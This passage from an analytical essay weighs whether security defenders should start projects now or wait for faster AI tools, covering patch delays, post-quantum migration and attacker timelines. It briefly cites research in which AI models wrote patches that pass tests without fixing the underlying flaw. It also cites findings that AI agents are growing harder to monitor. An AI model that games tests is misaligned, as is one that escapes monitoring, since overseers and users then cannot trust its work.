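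Anthropic also sees a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, and calls human review "the rate limiting step". Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent this year. By October, the models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in real software, and people had reviewed about 6,000. A model that finds flaws twice as fast would mainly add to the backlog.

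Anthropic's new scanning service lets maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which they then have to check themselves. It had sent out almost 5,000 of these by October. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck says had been published, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor ones and nine were still awaiting a decision. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many were arriving.

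Delay creates extra work too. Between September and November, ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the same flaw.

Some organisations have sped up their repairs. Anthropic wrote in its first Glasswing update, in May, that the bottleneck was the human capacity to review and report flaws and to "design and deploy patches". But it also reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These companies own the code and pay engineers to repair it. A volunteer with a day job can't increase repair capacity in the same way. The 12 months in the example project could therefore shrink if the team hired more reviewers, which it can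 do without waiting for better AI.

KIberblick's own small scanning service instead limits the number of reports. It checks each finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. Fifteen projects is a small sample, and KIberblick stands to gain from the comparison. Still, the result fits the idea that careful checking determines how many flaws get fixed.

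AI can also write the fixes, but people have to check those too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did, and few patches met that standard. The models often blocked some exploits but missed others, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and results from six difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine ones. But a skilled person needs time to recognise a faulty patch that passes its tests.

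### How long installation takes

A fix protects only the computers that have it, and most organisations take weeks or months to install one. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

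According to Security Point Break (2026), they fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30 percent more than the year before, but the total rose from 296 million to 527 million. The share they fixed fell from about a sixth to about an eighth. CPO Magazine notes that the data end in October 2025, so the slowdown began before this year's surge in flaws found by AI.

The rating agency Moody's found longer delays in an October 2026 report. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that half of the flaws attackers were known to be using remained unpatched after 87 days. For other flaws, the median was 107 days. Moody's used data from February 2026 and warns that repair times may have changed since.

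With delays like these, faster AI makes little difference to when users are safe. Suppose an AI takes a week to write a patch and organisations then take 87 days to install it. A tool that works twice as fast saves three and a half days out of 94. A team that waited six months for that tool would finish almost six months later than if it had started immediately with the slower one.

### Whether later models need more checking

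A faster computer does the same calculation as a slower one, so Gottbrath's astronomers could expect to trust next year's machine as much as this year's. But a stronger AI model may do the work differently or make mistakes that are harder to notice. If stronger models need more checking, waiting lengthens the human part of the project.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new AI models before their release, has found that these models are becoming harder to oversee. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI agent "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model that reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This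 matters most when a defensive team gives agents access to live systems, because the team then has to supervise what the agents do as well as check the code they submit.

An outside review of Anthropic's safety evidence raises a similar concern. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. If limited ability is the main reassurance, it weakens with each new model that a team waits for. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

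Neither finding shows how many extra hours a reviewer would need, and newer models may also save some. Anthropic says that maintainers used to receive mostly worthless reports from AI and now receive good ones. So the effect could go either way. The following figures, which are invented, show what it would do to the example project with 24 months of AI work and 12 months of human steps:

| Change in the human steps each time AI speed doubles | Best wait (months) | Finish | Months saved |
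|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 10.5 | 27.6 | 8.4 |
| No change | 8.8 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| 10% longer | 7.2 | 31.1 | 4.9 |
| 25% longer | 5.1 | 32.9 | 3.1 |

A team that can't change tools after it starts still has some reason to wait, even if newer models require much more checking. A team that can change tools should still start now, but it has less reason to adopt every new model immediately, because each may require extra checking. It might keep an older model, whose behavior its reviewers know, for the parts that are hardest to check and use the newest one where mistakes are easy to detect.

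### Letting a program do the checking

Sometimes the team doesn't have to trust the AI. Anyone can check a factorization of RSA-896 by multiplying the two primes, so it doesn't matter whether they came from an honest expert or a faulty machine.

A formal proof works the same way. In a proof checker such as Lean, the part that accepts or rejects each step can be small enough for experts to examine closely. If they trust it, they don't need to trust the proof's author, because the checker will reject a proof with a false step. People then don't need to do extra checking of the reasoning of a stronger or less predictable model, however long the proof is. This is a good reason to expect more from projects like Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries than from projects in which people have to read everything the AI writes.

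Suppose a proof checker replaces eight of the 12 months of human work in the example project. The best wait is still 8.8 months, because the AI part hasn't changed, but the team finishes in month 21.5 instead of month 29.5. If two of the remaining four months are for deciding what to prove, people can do that during the wait, and the team finishes in month 19.5.

This method is also limited by the need to decide what to prove. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they need. When Buzzard asked an AI for a definition, its first attempt was wrong. A checker can accept a wrong definition if it is well formed, and every theorem that uses it will then be about something other than what was intended. Fermat's Last Theorem takes only one line to state, but a full statement of what a web browser should do would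 be very long, and people with different views of how the browser should behave would disagree about the statement.

Reports of security flaws have the same weakness. A program can confirm that an input crashes another program, but not whether the crash matters. The outside firms that review Anthropic's findings reproduce each one, and they judged 94.2 percent valid. That figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code is hard to reach. Severity is also a matter of judgement. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

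Defensive jobs therefore differ in how much of the checking a program can take over. This table starts with the jobs where it can do the most:

| Job | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that software has a given property | Every step of the proof | Whether it is the right property, and whether the proof's assumptions match real machines |
| Rewriting C code in Rust | Most memory errors, and behaviour that the tests cover | Behaviour that the tests miss, and whether the maintainers can look after the new code |
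| Finding security flaws | Whether the fault can be reproduced | Whether an attacker could use it, and how urgent it is |
| Patching security flaws | Whether the known attack still works and the old tests pass | Whether the patch removes the cause and leaves everything else alone |
| Supervising AI agents on live systems | Whether they break rules that someone has written down | Whether their actions make sense, and what their reports leave out |

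The order is approximate. A rewrite with excellent tests may need less human checking than a proof about a badly understood system, and a one-line patch may need almost none.

A team with several kinds of jobs should have its reviewers start with those near the bottom of the table, because they need the most human work and gain the least from a later start. Proofs can wait more safely, provided that people start deciding now what to prove. All of these jobs except supervision also end with installation, which a proof checker doesn't shorten. At the pace Moody's measured, installation would still take about three months.

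## Deadlines, attackers and a job that grows

A starship crew that arrives a year late loses only that year, but an attack may come before a late defensive project can protect anyone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Cyber chief* that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell AI tools to defenders, which gives them a reason to sound urgent.

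### The last start date

The *last start date* is the latest date on which a project can begin and still meet its deadline. Suppose the example project has 24 months of AI work and then 12 of human work, as before, and the deadline is D months from now. The AI work then has to end by month D − 12. If the team always has current tools, solving the earlier finish-date formula for the start gives

last start = 6·log₂(2^((D − 12)/6) − 2.77)

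where 2.77 is the growth rate multiplied by the 24 months of AI work.

| Deadline (months from now) | Last start with current tools | Starts that work with locked-in tools |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.8 | none |
| 27 | 9.2 | none |
| 30 | 14.3 | months 6 to 12 |
| 36 | 22.4 | today to month 22.1 |

Moving the deadline from month 24 to month 30 lets the team start more than a year later. The extra six months come at the end of the AI work, when the tools are fastest, so they replace about a year of work at today's speed.

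With locked-in tools, the project can't finish before month 29.5, so it can't meet the 24-month deadline. It can meet the 30-month deadline only if the team waits between six and twelve months before starting. A team that starts today misses that deadline by six months.

A team that starts on the last possible date has no room for error. Suppose a team with current tools and a 30-month deadline starts in month 14.3. If its tools turn out to double in speed every 8 months instead of every 6, it finishes almost two months late. If it had started today, it would have finished in month 25 even with the slower doubling.

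If the deadline comes before month 23.5, the team cannot finish in time, whenever it starts. It then has to either do less, for instance by protecting only its most important systems, or hire more people to shorten the 12 months of human work.

### When nobody knows the date

Attackers don't announce their deadlines. Suppose the attack is equally likely to come at any time between month 18 and month 42. This table shows the chance that the project finishes first:

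| Start (months from now) | Finish with current tools | Chance of being in time | Finish with locked-in tools | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 77% | 36.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 24.4 | 73% | 32.0 | 42% |
| 6 | 25.5 | 69% | 30.0 | 50% |
| 12 | 28.6 | 56% | 30.0 | 50% |
| 18 | 32.6 | 39% | 33.0 | 38% |
| 24 | 37.4 | 19% | 37.5 | 19% |

The attack comes, on average, in month 30. A team that uses current tools and plans for that date can start as late as month 14.3, but it then has only an even chance of finishing in time.

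Finishing as early as possible gives the best chance of beating the attack, however likely each possible attack date is. An uncertain deadline therefore doesn't change the best start date, which is still today with current tools and month 8.8 with locked-in tools.

It does change the risk of waiting to save money. For a team with current tools, waiting one month from today saves about 0.7 of a month's AI budget and lowers the chance of success by about 1.1 percentage points. Waiting is worth it only if a successful attack would cost less than about 67 times the monthly budget, or $6.7 million for a team that spends $100,000 a month. This limit halves every six months, so by month 12 it is about $1.7 million. Many attacks on a hospital or a bank would cost more than that.

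### Mosca's inequality

People who protect secrets also have to consider that an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later. The best-known rule for this case concerns quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, though nobody has built one yet. *Post-quantum cryptography* refers to newer methods designed to resist attacks by such a computer.

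The rule is associated with Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo, who set out the problem in a short paper, *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). Let X be the number of years that the data must stay secret, Y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and Z the number of years until an attack becomes possible. An organisation is in trouble if

X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its encryption, its records must stay secret for ten years after it sends them, and an attack that breaks the old encryption is 12 years away. If the hospital starts now, it sends the last record under the old encryption in year 5. That record must stay secret until year 15, but anyone who kept a copy can read it from year 12.

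Rearranging the inequality shows that the latest time to start is Z − X − Y years from now. For the hospital, that was three years ago. It can no longer protect all its records, but each year sooner it finishes will protect another year's records.

*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the secrecy term at 25 to 75 years or more for national security information, and the migration at another five to ten years or more. Even at the low end of both ranges, an agency that starts migrating today is too late if the attack comes within 30 years.

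For digital signatures, X is zero. A signature shows, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. A forger must be able to fake it while people still rely on it, so nobody gains by recording signatures today. The last start date is then Z − Y, as for an ordinary deadline.

*Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies the rule to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, which depend on signatures. If they start migrating in 2026, they would finish between about 2029 and 2031, well before even an optimistic date of 2035 for the quantum computer. Among the cases it tried, migration failed only when it started around 2033 and the quantum computer arrived early. These results depend on quantum computers being the only threat.

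Nobody knows Z. According to *GAUGE* (2026), the best policy when the date is uncertain is to migrate once the estimated probability of an attack passes a threshold. If the date is known, this policy becomes Mosca's inequality.

Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, instead estimates what another year of delay costs. In simplified form, this cost is the value of the new data sent that year, times the share an attacker can record, times the chance that a quantum computer able to decrypt it arrives while the data still matters. The loss begins on the first day of the delay, although the attack may be a decade away. In a 2025 survey that Shaw uses, 26 experts put the chance of such a computer at 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within 15. If an organisation sends $1 million worth of ten-year secrets each year and an attacker can record half of them,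 each year of delay costs $140,000 to $245,000.

Shaw tried the method on four public software systems. In a national identity platform, the messages carrying people's registrations moved from sixth place to first on the list of things to fix, because they must stay secret for about 50 years. In a banking system, which keeps records for 5 to 15 years, the order didn't change. Shaw based the assumed inputs on public documentation, so the dollar amounts are only illustrations. Most of the uncertainty in them came from the value of the data and how much of it is new each year. The quantum computer's arrival date accounted for only 3 to 17 percent, so waiting for a clearer date would help a planner less than better estimates of the data.

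### The disclosures of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement gave many organisations a reason unrelated to quantum computers to think that Z might be smaller than they had assumed. The two companies told the US government first and are withholding the methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards.

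Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to those standards faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

The agencies have not named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred larger keys in its earlier guidance and would have listed them with or without a new attack. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the head of the internet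 company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. If Valsorda is right, 2035 is no longer an optimistic date for systems that sign with such curves.

Anthropic and OpenAI moved the date for their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already brought the US government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a deadline of 2029, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. An agency that needed six years and had planned to start in 2029, the latest start that would meet the 2035 deadline, would have had to start by 2024 to meet the new one.

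The same thing can happen to the example project. Suppose the team has current tools and a deadline in month 30, and is waiting until month 14.3 to start. In month 10 it learns that the deadline is really month 24. If it starts that day, it finishes in month 27.4, more than three months late. A team that had started at once would have met either deadline.

Migrations also tend to take longer than planned. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for signing the internet's address records. The US government ordered its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and almost 17 years later some federal domains were still unsigned. AI can search code for old encryption, but it can't replace a device whose algorithm is built into the hardware. Hurst notes that equipment bought today may still be running in 20 years.

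One reasonable argument for waiting is that the new methods might also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack was found before any production system used HAWK. In the week of the NSA's warning, Anthropic also published research that weakens the mathematics behind the two main US post-quantum standards, though it poses no practical threat. An organisation that waits a year would know more about which methods withstand attack.

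But it can get most of that benefit without waiting. Hurst and Valsorda both recommend moving now to the new method for exchanging keys. Hurst would use a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. *Cryptographic agility*, from the NCSC, recommends that organisations also build their systems so that they can change algorithms again. The team can then replace a tool it would otherwise be locked into, which removes the main reason to wait for a better one.

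Migration is more urgent for some organisations than for others. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, which asks organisations to migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and still recommends a measured approach for most users. Its chief technology officer said the discovery would remain a matter for national security, out of the reach of ordinary criminals. A company with no long-lived secrets can reasonably follow that timetable. But if a company's messages must stay secret for 20 years, each day of delay adds to the messages that attackers could record now and decrypt later.

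### A job that grows during the wait

The wait calculation assumes the job stays the same size, but a company that delays rewriting its C code keeps adding more C code.

Suppose the job grows at a continuous rate k until the team starts. After a wait of s months, its length at today's speed is N·e^(ks). With locked-in tools, the finish is

finish = s + N·e^(ks)·e^(−gs) = s + N·e^(−(g − k)s)

This is the starship formula with g − k in place of g. The critical duration becomes

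1/(g − k)

A growing job therefore has the same effect as slower progress in the tools. The next table applies this to the example project, with 24 months of AI work that grows during the wait and 12 months of human work that doesn't:

| AI work doubles every | Critical duration (months) | Best wait | Finish | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 8.7 | 8.8 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| 24 months | 11.5 | 8.5 | 32.0 | 4.0 |
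| 12 months | 17.3 | 5.7 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 26.0 | 0 | 36.0 | 0 |
| 6 months | no limit | 0 | 36.0 | 0 |

If the AI work doubles every year, the critical duration doubles from 8.7 to 17.3 months, and the team saves only one month by waiting. If the work grows as fast as the tools improve, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and waiting never helps, however long the job is.

The human work will probably grow too, since someone has to check the extra code. If both parts double every year, the team should start now even with locked-in tools. Each month of waiting would shorten the AI work by 1.4 months at first, but it would lengthen the human work by 0.7 months, and the wait itself takes a month.

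Some growth is easier to stop than to catch up with. The company could require its programmers to write all new code in Rust from tomorrow and leave the old code for later. That would set k to zero before any old code is translated, and waiting to translate it would then do much less harm.

### What the 2026 count of flaws measures

The job of dealing with known security flaws has grown very fast. VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would reach about 112,000, equivalent to doubling every ten months.

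The monthly figures rose faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, a doubling in about six and a half months. If the work of fixing flaws grew at that rate while tools doubled in speed every six months, the critical duration would be about eleven years, and almost no project would gain by waiting.

However, these counts probably exaggerate the growth of the job, because most of the flaws were in the software before anyone reported them. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI, and many of those people are defenders. Anthropic accounted for only 442 of the year's flaws, about half a percent, and the rest came from many other researchers and companies. When a defender finds an old flaw, the count rises, but the software is no more dangerous than before and its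 owner can now repair it. The rate k also depends on g here, because the same progress in AI that helps people find flaws should help them fix those flaws.

Attackers exploit only a small share of the listed flaws. VulnCheck estimates about 1.4 percent, and that share has stayed stable while the total doubled. Google counts exploited flaws more strictly and found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that growth rate, the count doubles in about 16 months. For a team that repairs only exploited flaws, the critical duration would then be about 14 months and the best wait for the example project 7.7 months, a little less than the original 8.8.

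So the answer depends on what the team has promised to do. If it must deal with every report, its job grows almost as fast as its tools improve. The job grows much more slowly if the team can tell which reports matter, but that judgement takes skilled people.

### A head start over attackers

Attackers can make a defensive project's deadline earlier. Their tools improve too, and they skip some of the slow steps. Suppose an attack and the defense against it would each take 36 months with today's tools. AI can do all of the attack's work, but 12 months of the defense is human work that better tools don't shorten. If both sides start now with equally good tools and replace them as better ones appear, the attackers finish in month 14.2 and the defenders in month 23.5.

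Now suppose the attackers' tools are always L months behind the defenders'. The attackers then finish in month

6·log₂(1 + 4.16·2^(L/6))

A six-month lag delays the attackers only to month 19.3. To finish first, the defenders need a lead of 10.6 months, or 12.7 months if they wait six months before starting. Hiring more reviewers could also close the gap. If the human work took two months instead of 12, the defenders would finish in month 13.5, ahead of attackers with equally good tools.

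AI companies try to provide such a lead by giving defenders their strongest models first. Anthropic began doing this in April with Mythos in Project Glasswing. According to its announcement, in November it released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The August open letter refers to a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

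A short wait is safe if the wait, the work and the installation together take no longer than the defenders' lead over attackers. Suppose defenders can find a flaw four months before attackers can. Writing the fix takes a week, and according to Moody's figures, half of organisations need more than 87 days to install it. Defenders could then wait about four weeks, but half of organisations would still be exposed when the attackers caught up. With a three-month lead, defenders would have no time to wait.

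Planners can't rely on knowing how long the lead will last. Restrictions on one company's model don't slow attackers who use someone else's, and Anthropic and OpenAI both point out that labs outside the United States are also doing this research. Publishing a fix can also end the lead early. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to work out which flaw a patch repairs and attack computers that don't have it yet.

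The two flaws known as PHP2Shell show how short defenders' lead can be. They are in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than website owners. TechTarget reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, though SC Media UK reported no known mass exploitation.

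Defenders were ahead in this case because they found the flaws first and had fixes ready within days of the leak becoming a danger. Five days without a mass attack is weak evidence that a longer delay would have been safe. The organisations that limited access had gained time in another way, since a site that fewer people can reach is harder to attack. Waiting is much less risky with a temporary measure like that in place, as long as the organisation can tolerate the inconvenience.

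Defenders may indeed be ahead so far. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1 percent of the flaws discovered with AI, and one of its researchers said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Google's later figures suggest that attackers are catching up, at least in how quickly they turn a published patch into an attack.

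### Protection before the project is finished

A team rewriting its programs has a reason to start early that a starship crew doesn't have. Once the team has rewritten half of them, it has removed many of their flaws, whereas a crew gains nothing from completing half a voyage.

Suppose the example team works through its 24 months of AI work and 12 months of human work one program at a time, and each program is safe as soon as people have installed the new version. If all the programs are equally dangerous, the average program stays exposed for the whole wait and half of the work. With locked-in tools,

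exposure = s + ½·(24 ÷ 2^(s/6) + 12)

The AI work counts for half as much as in the formula for the finish date, so the wait that gives the least exposure is the best wait for a job half as long. Halving the job length shortens the best wait by exactly one doubling time, from 8.8 months to 2.8.

A sensible team would begin with the most dangerous programs. The last column assumes that the first quarter of the work removes half of the danger:

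| Start (months from now) | Finish | Exposure, equally dangerous programs | Exposure, worst programs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| 2.8 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| 8.8 | 29.5 | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| 12 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 |

Exposure is measured in months of full danger, so two months at half the danger count as one. Waiting until month 8.8 to start gives the earliest finish, six and a half months sooner than starting today, but it leaves users more exposed. If the team deals with the worst programs first, the wait that minimizes exposure is only about ten days. These figures assume locked-in tools, the case in which waiting helps most.

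The switch to post-quantum encryption has already brought this kind of early benefit. According to Martin, it protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, years before the deadline for even the most important systems. Anyone recording that traffic now won't be able to read it when the older methods fail. An organisation that had postponed the switch until it could do everything at once would have permanently lost that protection for the traffic it sent in the meantime.

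Some defenses give little protection until they are finished. Hurst describes this problem with the certificates that computers use to recognise genuine websites and software. These certificates depend on a small number of trusted *roots*. Adding a stronger root doesn't protect a computer that still trusts the old one, because an attacker who can forge certificates will forge the old kind. Most of the protection comes only when the computer stops trusting the old root, and it can't do that until the websites and software makers it relies on have moved to the new one. A team replacing roots therefore has to plan backwards from the date it expects the attack.

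## What happens if everyone waits

The last of the six premises behind the wait calculation is that technology improves no matter who waits. A reader of Centauri Dreams wrote that waiting works only for someone who isn't making the hardware. In 1982, the reader had run a calculation for a year on a machine that cost $100,000. A three-year-old home computer worth $400 could later do the same job in under two hours, but if every buyer had waited, computer makers would have lost the sales that paid for faster machines.

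Whether a team's delay slows AI progress depends on the kind of progress it is waiting for. AI companies improve their general models for all their customers, so a hospital that puts off a defensive project has almost no effect on next year's models. Progress on a particular defense can depend on far fewer people. Improving a tool that translates C into Rust takes programs to try it on, tests that show whether the translation behaves like the original, and early versions whose failures show what to fix. If only a handful of teams do that work, it stops when they all decide to wait.

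Suppose half of the growth rate in the example project comes from better general models and half from teams working on the same kind of defense. One team can wait a year and still finish in month 21, because the others keep working. If all the teams wait, speed doubles every 12 months instead of every 6, and they finish in month 30.

### The archive behind AlphaFold

In biology, a fast method for predicting the shapes of proteins depended on decades of slow work. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment used to take years. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain, and in a 2020 contest its predictions were often about as accurate as experiments. People have since used it to predict the shapes of hundreds of millions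 of proteins.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 132,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) call these the product of "decades of painstaking and expensive" experiments. Although a biologist who spent the early 1990s working out one structure might seem to have set out in the slow ship, DeepMind would have had nothing to train AlphaFold2 on if the biologists had waited for a faster method.

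The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. It had 507 by 1990 and 10,959 by 1999, according to *PDB Statistics* from RCSB PDB, the American organisation that helps to run the archive. RCSB PDB counted 251,806 entries on 1 April 2026. More than 60,000 scientists have contributed, according to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*.

RCSB PDB's *Impact* estimates the cost of replacing the archive by assuming that each structure would cost $100,000 to work out again. The estimate was more than $20 billion for the first 200,000 structures, and RCSB PDB has since raised it to more than $23 billion. US agencies have committed $49.4 million to running the American part of the archive through 2028, about 0.2% of the replacement cost.

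AlphaFold2 may not have needed all of those structures. Ahdritz and colleagues built a copy of the system, trained it on random samples of the data, and scored its predictions from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched experiments. The copy reached 0.83 with the full data and passed 0.81 with only 10,000 protein chains, less than 8 percent of the total. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly better than the median score of the first AlphaFold in 2018, which DeepMind had trained on more than 100,000.

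At $100,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost about $1 billion, which a large company could afford. The archive had that many by 1999, two decades before anyone had a method that could make such good use of them. One could therefore argue that much of the later laboratory work was unnecessary for AlphaFold2, although the samples came from the modern archive, which is more varied than the 1999 archive. The copy did much worse when Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole families of shapes from the training data. They also warn that the score misses some of what a fully trained model learns, such as rarer structural features. And nobody could have known in 1999 how many structures would be enough.

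The archive also supplied the tests. Researchers have competed every two years since 1994 to predict protein structures in a contest called CASP, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). The organisers use structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. This let developers see which methods worked. For the 2024 contest, 56 laboratory groups supplied structures.

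RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, shows what can happen with less early work. Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 RNA structures in the archive. In the 2024 contest, AI methods predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and almost all predictions were poor unless the structure of a similar molecule was already known. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) says the main reason is probably the shortage of structures to train on, though RNA may also be harder to predict.

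The number of structures can't be the whole explanation, since the AlphaFold2 copy did fairly well with 1,000 protein chains. The copy also compared each protein with related ones from other species, and researchers often have few related sequences for an RNA molecule. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that RNAbpFlow, a newer method from Virginia Tech, does not need a large database of related sequences. It got 12 of 14 RNA structures right in a blind test, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3, though methods that use such databases still had an advantage on larger and more complicated RNA.

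Better methods can therefore make up for some missing data, which favours waiting. The protein case still supports early work, because the structures were useful long before AlphaFold existed, and biologists had good reason to start without foreseeing AI. For example, chemists used structures of an HIV enzyme to help design AIDS drugs.

### The case for leaving it until later

In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an early 2024 essay in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, described two of his projects that he could have postponed. One was the Breakthrough Game, which he made with the board game designer Justin Gary to lead teams through inventing something. Teams often came up with a dozen or more good ideas in an hour, and the two men were planning an improved version when GPT-4 turned out to be better than most people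 at generating ideas. Mollick wrote instructions that made it go through a similar process by itself and produce a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes.

For the other project, which took nearly a decade, Mollick's team at Wharton Interactive built games that teach business skills and put a great deal of effort into software toolkits that made such games easier to create. By 2024, written instructions to an AI model could do much of what the toolkits did. Mollick writes of both projects that "we could have waited".

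The same may happen with defensive projects. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, wants people to speed up work on protective AI tools, such as systems for forecasting, checking that treaties are followed, securing computers and detecting new diseases. But in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), it accepts that companies will build most valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible, and finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades.

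Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that if a charity builds a tool first, a company that would have built it may put its engineers on something else, so the world gets the same tool at about the same time. Early work can also become irrelevant, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived. Even useful early work may take very little effort to repeat once AI can do it.

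The people best able to build a defense usually have other urgent work. If a security engineer spends this year on a tool that AI could build in a week next year, some of that other work goes undone. Forethought recommends that where people can "just wait and have it done cheaply later", they should consider doing so and work on something else. Freeing their time is a stronger reason to wait than saving money as prices fall, because a grant can replace money more easily than it can replace an experienced engineer.

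### What early work can change

Forethought still thinks the market leaves gaps. It expects that extra effort could bring forward the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but less profitable or less obvious ones by many months or even years. These are estimates, and Forethought doesn't measure how much any past project sped up an application. They are especially plausible for defenses, because a company can't easily charge for preventing an attack.

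A few months can matter if they change which capability comes first. Suppose attackers will be able to use a new kind of attack in month 18, and companies left to themselves will have the defense ready in month 20. Speeding up the defense by three months makes it ready in month 17, before the attack. If the companies would have had the defense ready in month 16 anyway, it comes first with or without the extra effort. If they would have had it ready in month 30, it still comes after the attack, but users are exposed for nine months instead of twelve.

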